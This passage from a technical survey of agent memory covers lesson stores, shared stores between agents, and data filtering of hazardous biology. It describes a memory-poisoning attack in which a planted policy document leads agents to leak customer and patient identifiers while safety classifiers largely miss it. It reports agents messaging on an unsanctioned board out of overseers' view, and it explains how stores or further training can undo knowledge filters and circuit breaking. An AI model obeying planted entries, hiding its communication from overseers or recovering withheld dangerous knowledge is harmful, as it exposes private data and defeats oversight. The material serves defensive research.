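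The software compares the new request with past requests and, by default, takes the lessons from the most similar task. It adds their titles and contents to the agent's instructions and tells the agent to discuss at each step whether to use them. The agent did worse with lessons from more than one task. On the shopping tasks, it succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 49.7% with lessons from one past task and 44.4% with lessons from four. The researchers suggest that the extra lessons conflict or distract the agent.

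### What the lessons were worth

The main test used 684 tasks from WebArena, which are carried out on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a site for managing code. The researchers compared ReasoningBank with an agent that had no memory and with two earlier designs: Synapse, which stores whole trajectories, and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which extracts common routines from successful ones. All three memories retrieved and added entries in the same way, so the comparison isolates the effect of what each one stores. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

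| Model | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

ReasoningBank scored highest with every model, about four to six points above the better of the other two memories. The agent also needed fewer steps, for example 8.3 instead of 9.7 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On SWE-Bench-Verified, where an agent fixes bugs in real software projects, the success rate rose from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

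The gains were much smaller on Mind2Web, which counts a task as complete only if every step is correct. On unfamiliar kinds of website, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 1.6% of tasks with the lessons, up from 1.0% without them. It got 36.6% of individual steps right, up from 31.9%, so the lessons helped it choose actions but rarely helped it complete a whole task.

When the agent learned from its failures as well as its successes, its success rate on the shopping tasks rose from 46.5% to 49.7%. The difference is about six tasks out of 187, so it is weak evidence by itself. AWM, which looks for routines to repeat, dropped from 44.4% to 42.2% when the researchers gave it failed trajectories. That makes sense, because a failed attempt may contain a warning but has no routine worth repeating.

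The researchers also had the agent attempt each task five times and compare the attempts before writing any lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised the WebArena result from 48.8% to 51.8%. Comparing attempts can expose a strategy that worked by luck, but it requires running every task several times.

### Training an agent to manage its memory

ReasoningBank's software adds every new lesson and never removes one. AgeMem, which Yu and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, has commands to add, update and delete entries. In training, the model first has a conversation that contains useful facts. The software then clears the context but keeps the store, and sends some irrelevant messages. Finally, it asks a question that requires the earlier facts. The reward for the final answer also applies to the earlier decisions about what to store, so the model learns to store what it will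 need.

The researchers trained AgeMem on one set of questions and tested it on five benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, it averaged 41.96, compared with 28.05 without memory and 37.14 for the best rival system. With the same commands but no training, it averaged 33.43, so more than half of the gain came from training. With Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 43.97 to 54.31, and most of that gain also came from training.

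Part of the agent's reward depends on what share of its stored entries are useful, as estimated by another model that can see the question and the expected answer. The agent also earns a reward for keeping its store up to date, but the formula gives the full reward for any update or deletion, even one that removes a correct entry. Other parts of the reward should discourage this when the entry matters to the final question, but otherwise nothing in the formula penalises it.

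Even with this incentive, the trained models rarely deleted anything. On the question-answering benchmark, the Qwen2.5 agent added 1.64 entries per task and deleted 0.08, or about 20 additions for each deletion. The Qwen3 agent made about 12 additions for each deletion. An agent that deletes so rarely would not keep a long-lived store small. The training also gave these agents no reason to delete an accurate and useful entry on a dangerous subject.

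### How a lesson loses its sources

A raw record has a date and describes one occasion, so someone who doubts it can look at what happened just before and after. A lesson is meant to omit much of that detail, because advice tied to one web page is of little use on another. Zhao and colleagues instruct the model not to mention the trials in its rules, and ReasoningBank's prompt for comparing several attempts prohibits references to specific websites and requests.

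Each revision makes a lesson harder to trace to its source. In ExpeL, the model may edit a rule after reading other trials, so the final wording can combine evidence from many trials, and the rule's count doesn't record which ones. In AgeMem, an update replaces the old text. The software can store an entry's source as metadata, but the command for adding entries requires only the text.

The model also writes lessons from attempts that followed older lessons, so the influence of a wrong lesson can continue after someone deletes it. ReasoningBank stores the original request and trajectory beside each group of lessons, so a reviewer can find their immediate source. It has no separate field for the older lessons the agent was following at the time, so the reviewer would have to look for them in the agent's comments, which the instructions require but which may be incomplete.

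Reflections in *Generative Agents* keep pointers to the entries they cite, so a curator who deletes an observation could find the reflections that cite it. However, the model selects which entries to cite, and the software doesn't check that they support the conclusion. The pointers also can't trace knowledge that came from the model's weights, such as the claim about Adam Smith.

A lesson may also contain information that appears in no document. An agent can work out from its own mistake that it should open the full order history, without finding that advice on a web page. The judge's errors can likewise produce false lessons that come from no document. If the judge had approved the answer that gave the latest purchase date, the model would next have been prompted to explain why the attempt succeeded. It might then have recommended the table of recent orders, in a lesson that looked just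 like a sound one.

Even if a developer filtered a training corpus by topic and removed every document about a procedure, an agent could still try many versions of the procedure and write down the one that worked. The experiments here involved websites, games and software faults, so they don't show how well an agent could do this with a dangerous subject.

Curators can read three lessons much faster than the trajectory of up to 30 steps behind them. But a general lesson may not contain the words that a topic filter looks for. For example, "If the first method stalls, lower the temperature and repeat" could be about bread dough or a chemical weapon. A filter would also need to check the original request, which ReasoningBank keeps.

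### What the systems check before storing an entry

As the table shows, all five systems judge how useful an experience will be to the agent, either before or while they record it.

| System | Check | Effect on what it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | The model rates each event's importance | None: the rating affects retrieval, and the software stores every event |
| Reflexion | A fixed rule, an answer key or a model decides whether the attempt failed | The model writes a note after a failure |
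| ExpeL | The model compares new rules with existing ones | It adds rules that are general and different from the others, and later votes can remove them |
| ReasoningBank | The model judges whether the attempt succeeded | The verdict selects the instructions for writing lessons, and the software stores lessons in either case |
| AgeMem | The trained model decides whether an entry is worth adding | It leaves out what it doesn't expect to need |

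None of these designs has a step that rejects entries by topic or checks lessons against an independent source. How such lessons affect an agent's safety is a separate question from whether they help it finish tasks.

A topic check would fit naturally into ReasoningBank's judging step, since the judge already reads every trajectory before the model writes any lessons. Judging takes about 4% of the text that the system processes for each task, so one more question would add little processing. But the judge was wrong about a quarter of the time when deciding whether a shopping task had succeeded. A developer would have to measure separately how well it detects dangerous knowledge, particularly when that knowledge is spread over several steps that each look harmless.

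## ShareMem and XferAgent: experience passed between agents

ReasoningBank's lessons help only the agent that learned them. If every employee of a company has their own copy of an agent, each copy may have to learn separately how the expenses website works. Copying one agent's store to another can avoid this, as AutoGPT's partial success with Voyager's programs suggested. In two systems from autumn 2026, ShareMem and XferAgent, many agents add to one shared store as they work. ShareMem's designers wanted agents to share useful procedures without applying one user's tastes to another. XferAgent's designers wanted agents built on different software to use each other's lessons.

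### ShareMem: common procedures, private preferences

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides what ShareMem remembers into preferences and experiences. A preference is a personal requirement, such as extra ice in a drink. An experience is a procedure that also lists which preferences to look up. An invented example might read: "When the user orders a drink, look up their preferred temperature and size, find the shop, place the order and check the options." The experience doesn't specify a temperature, so the agent that receives it finds "extra ice" in its own user's memory.

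An experience goes through two rounds of editing before other users' agents can read it. First, a language model acting as local manager reads the record of a task together with up to five similar experiences from the same user. It can add, replace or remove an entry in that user's collection, or leave the collection unchanged. It is instructed to replace names, addresses, prices and other specific values with placeholders. Each accepted edit then goes to a shared manager, also a language model, which compares it with up to five similar entries in the common pool and makes its own decision.

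The shared manager decides independently, so removing an experience from one user's memory may not remove the version that everyone else reads. A curator would have to find and delete the shared version separately. The managers' edit commands contain only an entry's text, so the software would have to record the entry's source some other way.

For each new task, the software picks a total of up to five experiences from the user's own collection and the common pool, prioritizing those from the same website or type of service. It also fetches up to ten of the user's preferences, and the agent can search for more while it works. The software restricts that search to the current user, so an agent can't read anyone else's preferences.

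Hu, Zhao and colleagues tested ShareMem with four models on three benchmarks. Mind2Web has 252 tasks on recorded web pages, which they divided among 20 simulated users. VitaBench 2.0 has 771 delivery, shopping and travel tasks for 56 users. In MemoryCode, the model must write code that follows each user's changing rules. For Qwen 3.6-27B, the table shows the percentage of correct steps on Mind2Web, the percentage of completed tasks on VitaBench, and a score out of 100 on MemoryCode. Mind2Web doesn't include user preferences, so two of the settings don't apply to it.

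| What the agent can read | Mind2Web | VitaBench 2.0 | MemoryCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 36.9 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Own user's preferences | – | 26.9 | 59.8 |
| Own user's preferences and experiences | 43.1 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| ShareMem | 47.2 | 29.1 | 69.3 |
| ShareMem and other users' preferences | – | 25.9 | 67.4 |

ShareMem beat the user's own memory with all four models, but most of the improvement over no memory came from the user's own history. Sharing added 2.4 to 4.1 points on Mind2Web, 1.3 to 2.5 on VitaBench and 0.2 to 2.9 on MemoryCode.

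The last row of the table shows that warning labels don't always stop agents from misusing what is in a store. In that setting, the software labeled other users' preferences as belonging to those users, and the instructions told the agent not to let them override its own user's. Some agents used them anyway. One ordered hot milk tea for a user who wanted extra ice, because somebody else had once ordered it hot. An audit by a language model confirmed such misuse in 3.5% (235 of 6,809) of the failed VitaBench tasks where the agent had seen other people's preferences. The figure was 10.7% for Google's Gemma 4 on MemoryCode. The true rates may be higher, because nobody measured how many cases the audit's first screening missed.

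### When sharing helped

The Mind2Web result comes from a setup that favours sharing, in which no user had experience of the test website. When Hu, Zhao and colleagues divided the same material so that users had their own experience of the website for about half the tasks, the gain from sharing fell from 4.1 points to 1.3. When users had it for 99% of the tasks, the gain disappeared (−0.1 points).

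A shared store is therefore most useful to an agent that lacks the relevant experience. That is a problem for a developer who filters training data to keep certain knowledge out of a model, because the store might supply that knowledge. The experiment varied only the agents' memories, not their weights, so it can't show whether a shared store would fill a gap in the weights equally well.

The benefit of sharing also depended on the quality of the experiences. In the main test, these came from human demonstrations. When the researchers used agents' own attempts instead, including the mistakes, ShareMem's score fell from 46.6% to 40.7%, while the score with the user's own memory fell from 41.9% to 40.4%. The advantage of sharing shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3.

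Having more entries did not improve the shared pool. On MemoryCode, the researchers compared ShareMem with a version that skipped the local round of editing and another that only added entries, running each on three groups of users.

| Method | Shared entries in each group | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of editing | 40, 17, 1 | 69.3 |
| Shared round only | 67, 79, 82 | 65.6 |
| Adding only | 462, 467, 493 | 65.7 |

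Hu, Zhao and colleagues suspect that near-duplicates compete for the five places in the context. But size alone can't explain the scores, since pools of about 76 entries did no better than those of about 470. The careful editing may have mattered more. The best score, 71.7, came from the group with a single shared entry, where most of the useful guidance must have been local. This is encouraging for curators, because a person can read 40 entries in a few minutes.

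A strict filter may also lower the success rate less than one would expect. In another Mind2Web test, agents started with empty memories, and the software kept only attempts in which a minimum share of the steps was correct. Raising that minimum from 50% to almost 100% cut the number of accepted attempts from 192 to 34, yet ShareMem's success rate stayed between 37.8% and 39.0%. However, the final pool covered only 15 websites instead of 58.

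### XferAgent: what leaves the agent and what stays

*XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a local store and connects all the agents to a shared one. After a task is graded, the software turns the attempt into an experience and marks it as a success or a failure. A failure entry describes the strategy that went wrong or a check the agent should have made, but leaves out the wrong answer.

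The local copy can keep details such as tool call results and the agent's intermediate plans. Before contributing an experience to the shared store, the software removes the original task, the final answer and the full trajectory. An identifier links the shared version to the local copy.

Different agents often learn much the same thing, so the software looks for existing entries of the same type (success or failure) that are similar enough to the new one. If it finds none, it creates a separate entry, and if it finds one, it merges the two. If it finds several, it merges the new entry with the best match only when that match leads the next by a set margin, 0.03 by default. It would therefore merge if the top two similarities were 0.97 and 0.93, but create a separate entry if they were 0.95 and 0.94. A merged entry keeps the provenance of all its contributors.

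An agent looking for help receives the identifiers and embeddings of the shared entries and compares them with its task locally. It sends back only the identifiers and similarity scores of the best matches, so the wording of the task stays private, although the scores still reveal which entries it resembles. The shared store then follows links from those matches to related experiences and returns a connected group.

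The software then combines this group with the agent's local experiences and ranks them by similarity to the task and by past results. For an experience in both stores, the score for past results is

$$s = \frac{z + \kappa\, s_{\text{others}}}{n + \kappa}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times this agent has had the experience in its prompt, and $z$ is the sum of its results on those tasks. The score $s_{\text{others}}$ comes from the other agents' results, and $\kappa$ sets how much weight it gets. Suppose $\kappa$ is 2 and the others' score is 0.7. For an agent that has never had the experience in its prompt, the score starts at 0.7. If the agent then fails three out of four tasks with it, the score drops to (1 + 1.4)/6 = 0.4. Each task's result counts toward the score of every experience in the prompt, whether or not the agent followed it.

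### How much XferAgent improved the agents

The main tests were GAIA (questions that require reasoning and tools), ALFWorld (household tasks) and MBPP (short programming problems). Li, Bai and colleagues compared XferAgent with a baseline without memory and with five other systems, three of which appear here. Agent KB is an earlier shared store, and ExpGraph links experiences in a graph. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

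| Memory | GAIA, Qwen3-Next-80B | GAIA, GPT-5.6 Luna | ALFWorld | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 48.2 | 84.7 | 50.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 26.9 | 46.2 | 85.0 | 46.7 |
| Agent KB | 28.9 | 46.5 | 88.3 | 50.0 |
| ExpGraph | 27.2 | 47.5 | 88.3 | 48.3 |
| XferAgent | 29.6 | 52.2 | 88.7 | 53.3 |

XferAgent came first everywhere, but often by very little. It beat the best rival by two questions out of 301 on GAIA with Qwen, one task out of 274 on ALFWorld, and two problems out of 60 on MBPP. The clearest result was with GPT-5.6 Luna, where XferAgent answered 12 more questions than the agent without memory and all five rival memories made the agent worse.

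Even that result could be partly due to luck. In a smaller test with 45 GAIA questions, the researchers changed two settings that turned out not to affect which experiences the agent received. Accuracy still varied between 46.7% and 57.8%.

On the full set of GAIA questions, the agent scored 46.8% with local experience alone, 50.8% with shared experience alone and 52.2% with both. Li, Bai and colleagues write that local experience contributed more, but removing the shared store lowered the score by 5.3 points, compared with 1.3 for removing the local one.

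One experiment tested whether agents built on two different frameworks, SmolAgents and OWL, could help each other by sharing experience. Each agent learned from 20 questions and added to a shared store, which one SmolAgents agent then used to answer 60 new questions. Its average score across three difficulty levels was 40.4% when the store drew on two agents, 47.2% with four and 55.0% with eight. The amount of experience grew with the number of agents, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of mixing frameworks. The results support transfer between frameworks, but they provide little evidence about transfer between models because all the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

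### Useful and private is not the same as safe

Both systems filter shared experience for usefulness and privacy. On VitaBench, ShareMem learns only from tasks that earned full marks, and its managers keep procedures that other people could reuse. XferAgent favours experiences that preceded successes and that several agents contributed. Neither team tested for hazardous content. ShareMem's instructions let a manager remove an entry that proves "wrong or unsafe", but they don't define "unsafe", and the surrounding instructions are about orders, bookings and personal needs such as allergies.

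If a recipe for a poison works, it could pass through both systems, because it is reusable and need not mention anyone's name or address. XferAgent would also rank it higher as more agents succeeded with it.

The privacy protection also has limits. Li, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that removing the task, answer and trajectory provides no formal privacy guarantee, which would be a mathematical limit on how much anyone could infer about a contributor from the shared entries. A lesson might still reveal a client or a project through some unusual detail. XferAgent penalises entries that risk disclosure, but this had no effect in the ALFWorld test because every shared entry had a risk score of zero. ShareMem relies on a model following instructions, and Hu, Zhao and colleagues don't report how often a private detail gets through.

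Removing private material can also make dangerous material harder to recognise. XferAgent removes the request before sharing the lesson that came from it, and a general lesson can be hard to judge without that request. A filter for hazardous topics would work best on the contributor's side, before the request is removed. But the operator of the shared store may not have access to the contributor's side, and contributors may have different rules or none.

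### Who controls a store with many writers

No single person knows everything that goes into a company's shared store or a public registry where strangers publish skills, so control passes to whoever sets the rule for admitting entries. The natural rule of trusting what several agents agree on can fail because agents copy one another. If one agent reads a false claim in the store and repeats it in its own words, the claim seems to have a second independent source. News of the party in Smallville, which was true, spread in much the same way.

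*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight rules for admitting claims to a shared store, using teams of six agents working on fictional scenarios. These are the percentages of false and true claims that four of the rules admitted with two of the models.

| Rule | Qwen3.5-9B: false | Qwen3.5-9B: true | Claude Opus 5: false | Claude Opus 5: true |
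|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of cited sources | 100 | 96 | 67 | 53 |
| Same model as judge | 100 | 100 | 47 | 44 |
| Two independent sources | 31 | 13 | 25 | 11 |
| Authoritative source type | 16 | 48 | 12 | 35 |

The judges did not separate true claims from false ones. Claude Opus 5 rejected more claims than Qwen did, but it accepted a slightly larger share of the false claims than of the true ones. Requiring two independent sources kept out most of the false claims but also nearly all of the true ones, many of which had only one source.

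What gets admitted to the store matters because the agents that read it hardly ever questioned its contents. When the store held a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, an agent answering from the store alone repeated the claim 97% to 99% of the time.

The fourth rule admits a claim only if it is recent, uncontradicted and labelled as coming from an authoritative source. It did best, but it relies on the label being accurate. None of the rules available to a real operator consistently stopped false claims in all three forms the researchers tried: exact copies, rewordings, and rewordings with an authoritative label.

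An admission rule also can't govern a channel the operator doesn't know about. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board in July.

### A planted document that agents read as policy

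Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, studied deliberate abuse of this trust. They built a reporting system in which one agent looked up company policies, another summarised them and a third wrote the report. All three read from the same store of 90 genuine documents, and the software saved their outputs there after each session. They then added a document that looked like an ordinary compliance policy but led the agents to put customer or patient identifiers in reports where privacy rules forbid them. They repeated the experiment with 70 such documents.

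The store kept no record of who had supplied a document, so the planted one reached the agents the same way as the real policies. It caused additional disclosures in 65 of the 70 cases. In the other five, the main model, gpt-oss-20b, disclosed the identifiers even without it. In those 65 cases, the share of the agents' outputs that contained a forbidden identifier rose by an average of 69 percentage points with gpt-oss-20b and by 51 to 64 points with four other models. In 59 cases, gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning cited the planted document as its authority.

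Four safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or unsafe, checked the documents on upload and on retrieval, and then the finished reports. AprielGuard, whose training covered memory poisoning, and Granite Guardian flagged nothing. WildGuard flagged 14% of the documents on upload and 30% of the reports, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 20% of the reports, although the paper's abstract says that all four detected nothing.

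The researchers made the test hard on purpose by keeping only documents that seemed plausible and harmless. Reviewers who knew nothing of the study had rated most of them. The same classifiers caught all ten entries written in the style of two earlier attacks, but two of the classifiers did not flag false policies that looked real.

With 14 of the most effective documents, the share of outputs without a violation fell within five sessions to about a fifth of its starting level and remained at that level after 20. The researchers call the problem a misattribution gap because an operator who sees an agent misbehave is likely to blame the model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey that cites the study, warns that operators may then retrain a model when they should quarantine its memory. Retraining changes the weights but leaves the planted document in place.

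The evidence that automated tools make this mistake is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract says that the attribution system blamed the model in all 64 cases tested, but only one of the three methods did so. Another blamed the memory in half the cases, and the third called every case ambiguous. Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that no audit of the model can distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model. The proof holds for an auditor who sees only session logs and can't tell the planted policy from a harmless document. An auditor who can run the same model without the suspect entry has a much better chance of telling the two apart.

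They also tested that remedy. Their software removed frequently retrieved entries one at a time and reran the agents until the violation stopped. It found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. In the three failures, deleting the document no longer stopped the violation. gpt-oss-20b kept producing patient identifiers, apparently because it picked them up from the clinical vocabulary in earlier outputs.

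### Labels that survive, and summaries that lose them

The most successful defence relied on provenance. Ahad and colleagues labelled each uploaded document "external" and stored the label with the text, so it persisted across sessions. When an agent retrieved such a document, the software removed any instructions about which fields to include. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks in the main comparison. Unlike the labels in ShareMem's test, this one triggered a fixed software rule rather than relying on the model to act on it. In a separate breakdown by subject and model, the defence stopped every financial attack but failed with two of the models on medical records, again because they inferred the identifiers from what had accumulated in the store.

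These results come from models with at most about 20 billion parameters and mainly from one software framework, so the success rates may not carry over to stronger agents. The more general weakness is that when an agent summarises an external document, the software saves the summary as the agent's own work, without the label. The planted policy can then return as internal knowledge.

A derived entry would have to inherit the history of its sources to prevent this. XferAgent partly does this by linking each new shared experience to the shared experiences that were in the agent's prompt. ReasoningBank has no separate field for such links. The link shows that the agent could have read an entry, but not whether the entry influenced the result. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) states that provenance for agent memory "remains underdeveloped" and recommends that each entry carry its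 source, time of writing, changes, later uses, and any conflict or withdrawal.

*MemLineage* (2026) describes a store that comes closer to this. It records which entries were in the model's context when the model wrote a new one, and estimates how strongly each contributed. Deleting an entry adds a marker with the reason, while a fingerprint of the original stays in the log, so nobody can change the history unnoticed. The estimates are the weak point, because the store treats a new entry as trusted if no earlier entry scores above a set threshold. If an estimate is too low, a summary of a planted document could be treated as trusted.

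## Deep Ignorance: what a model trained on filtered data does with facts it is given

A true entry can do harm, just as a false planted policy can, if it gives a model information that the developer deliberately kept out of its weights. In August 2025 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published an experiment on this case in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They removed a branch of biology from a training corpus, trained language models on the rest, and then gave the models some of the missing facts to read.

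The models differed only in their training text and in any safeguards added afterwards. Each has 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion, a phase called annealing, also included academic papers, Wikipedia and examples of following instructions.

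The branch they removed is a proxy for dangerous biology. It consists of published research, much of it on viruses, that relates to biological weapons but that experts consider harmless in itself. Using a proxy let the researchers describe their methods openly, but their results don't cover the material a developer would most want to keep out.

### A keyword list and a classifier

A language model read 15,231 papers on the subject and picked out technical terms that rarely appear elsewhere, to be used in the filter. After a second round of checks, the list had 6,178 terms. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms and kept those with fewer than two, which were more than 90% of the documents. The rest could go on to a classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It read each document in chunks and rejected the whole document if any chunk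 scored above a threshold.

The strong filter used the keyword list alone and removed every document that contained two or more terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the annealing phase. The weak filter was the same in the main phase, but in the annealing phase the classifier could clear documents flagged by the list for keeping, so the filter removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents. Running both stages over the entire corpus would add 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

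In tests, the keyword list caught 98% of the documents on the subject, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. That share was probably much lower on the web, because relevant documents are rarer there than in the test set, where they made up more than a third. When the researchers added the classifier and set it to reject only documents it scored above 0.5, the filter removed just 0.94% of the main corpus. Most of what the strong filter removed was therefore probably harmless.

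### What the filtered models did not know

The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions with four options each. One asks which viral vectors can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A model can score 46% without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a second version that never shows the model the options together. Software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

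The table shows the percentage of correct answers on each test. The last column is MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Guessing would score 25% on either biology test.

| Training text | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |

When the answer options were scored separately, the strong filter reduced the model's score to chance. On the multiple-choice version, both filtered models scored about ten points above chance, perhaps because they could still rule out implausible options. The unfiltered model scored lower than Llama 3.1 8B, a popular open model of similar size, which got 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. The filters therefore had less knowledge to keep out than they would have in a stronger model.

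General knowledge hardly declined, even though the strong filter removed about a twelfth of the corpus. EleutherAI took this as a sign that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

### Putting the knowledge back by training

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further. Deep Ignorance tested how long the effect of filtering would last by training its models twice on 24,453 papers about the missing subject. This came to 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. The filtered models improved but still did worse than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps.

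This resistance would cost little to overcome. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing. The estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable papers to train on, and O'Brien and colleagues expect getting those papers to be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions, for example, cost over $200,000 to make. A large store of entries on the subject could spare an attacker some of the work of gathering material.

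### The same facts in the context

In the test most relevant to agents, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the papers on the filtered-out subject and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. An expert was supposed to know the answer without the abstract, while a non-expert was supposed to find the question hard without it and trivial after reading it. Each model took the test in a closed-book form, with only the question and options, and in an open-book form, with the abstract also in its context.

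The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but came close to the unfiltered model when given them. A small gap remained, and EleutherAI's blog post about the study, *Deep Ignorance*, suggests that the best results may require knowledge in the weights as well as in the context.

So one paragraph of text gave the model almost all it needed to answer a question that the filter was meant to prevent it from answering, while 305 million tokens of further training had not fully undone the filter. This comparison somewhat understates the filter's effect, because an abstract helps with one question and leaves the weights unchanged, so someone has to find the right abstract for each new question. But an agent's store does that job. EleutherAI likens the open-book test to retrieval that never fails, with no irrelevant or misleading passages. Real retrieval is worse, as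 the example of the broken build showed, but a store doesn't have to be perfect to defeat a filter that depends on the model never seeing the text.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that if an agent can find a harmful document with a search tool, its user could have found the document without the agent, so the model adds little risk. This is fair for public web pages but less convincing for a store, which may hold lessons that agents worked out themselves and that no search engine has indexed. If the store is shared, the user may never have seen the entry that the agent relies on.

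### What circuit breaking adds

Deep Ignorance also tests circuit breaking, a short round of extra training after the main one that affects how a model reads. It trains the model to keep its internal activity unchanged on ordinary text. On text about the forbidden subject, it pushes that activity in a direction unrelated to the original, so that the model can't make sense of the text. A filtered model with circuit breaking failed to answer the biology questions correctly even when the abstract it was given contained the answer.

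Circuit breaking is valuable for an agent with a store because it takes effect when the model processes an entry, regardless of who wrote the entry or how it got past the checks. But it is also indiscriminate, so a vaccine researcher's agent could no longer make sense of its notes on viruses.

Circuit breaking is easy to remove from a model whose weights are public. When the researchers took an unfiltered model with circuit breaking and trained it further on ordinary Wikipedia text, its biology scores quickly recovered, although the text was unrelated to biology. The same training did not teach the filtered models any biology. Each method covers a weakness of the other, but no defence in the study withstood the combination of further training and supplied text.

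Teaching the models false biology did not help. The researchers had Claude rewrite the papers with deliberate errors, then mixed the altered papers into the annealing phase. On most tests, the false papers were more likely to raise the models' scores than to lower them. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess.

### From a short answer to a long procedure

Picking one of four options takes less understanding than carrying out a procedure. In the open-book test, a model could often succeed by matching words in the abstract to words in an option. Someone following a laboratory protocol has to know what the terms mean, fill in steps the writer left out as obvious, and notice when something has gone wrong. A model that was never trained on text about the subject might fail at all of this, even with the full protocol in its context.

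It is unclear how much understanding the questions required. The paper describes them as trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, but Claude was prompted to write questions that need "solid background knowledge". If Claude followed the prompt, the filtered models' good scores are more impressive, and more worrying, than if the questions had required only simple matching.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that missing background knowledge could matter a great deal. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and had them answer health questions in their own words. When the filter removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, correctness fell by a factor of about ten. One model began its answer with the claim that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria".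 A model this confused would presumably struggle to use a clinical manual, but the study didn't test this, because the questions came without any supporting text.

The other study, *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), directly tested how models use supplied text, but their training data had not been filtered by topic. Adding the right passage raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score by only 4.2 percentage points overall. The passages helped it answer some questions it had not known, but it then got many wrong that it had previously answered correctly. With ordinary, imperfect retrieval, its score fell by 3.0 points. The models had to produce the exact answer instead of choosing from a list. O'Brien and colleagues' models are about the same size, so their multiple-choice results may well exaggerate how well those models can use a text.

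The test may also understate the risk. It supplied one abstract and allowed one answer, whereas an agent can look up an unfamiliar term, fetch another entry, try a step and record what happened. The store may also contain the background that the model lacks. The filter targeted a specialised branch of biology, not the chemistry, arithmetic and general laboratory practice that any procedure depends on. Missing background probably does hold back a small model with a long protocol, but it would be unwise to rely on this with a capable agent. It would not be hard to measure the effect by having a filtered model work through a harmless but unfamiliar procedure from its own notes.

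### Filtering in larger models

Newer studies mostly find that filtering has a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models of increasing size on filtered data. To predict medical text as well as their largest model, an unfiltered model would need about one thirtieth as much computation when they had filtered whole documents, and less than one seven-thousandth as much when they had filtered individual tokens.

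Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in models that process protein sequences instead of language. They removed viral proteins from the training data and measured how well models of up to 3 billion parameters predicted the effects of mutations. Increasing model size improved the filtered models' predictions for viral proteins only 36% as much as it improved the unfiltered models', compared with 99% as much for other proteins. This is because larger models would have learned more from the missing data.

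Relearning still takes little training. At 3 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing. *DETER* (2026) reports that a filtered language model of about 1 billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. It needed 2.09 million when the developers had also trained it to do badly on such text. Both figures are far below the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. A model may learn a field's style and vocabulary much sooner than the facts that an exam tests, which could explain part of the difference, but the gap is too wide to treat 305 million tokens as the amount generally needed to undo a filter.

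All of these models are small compared with the ones that run commercial agents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering, and whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless documents that passed a filter. Some developers do not yet filter by dangerous subject. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content before training, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for later.

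None of this suggests that size will fix the open-book problem. Larger models are generally better at using what is in their context, so they may lose less when the knowledge is missing from their weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes an alternative in which training gathers the unwanted knowledge into a few weights that the developer then deletes. The paper says this method will probably have the same weakness when someone supplies the information in the context. Researchers have given a memory to models after unlearning, but for models that never learned the subject, the open-book test remains the closest evidence of what adding a memory would do.

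### Applying the filter to a store

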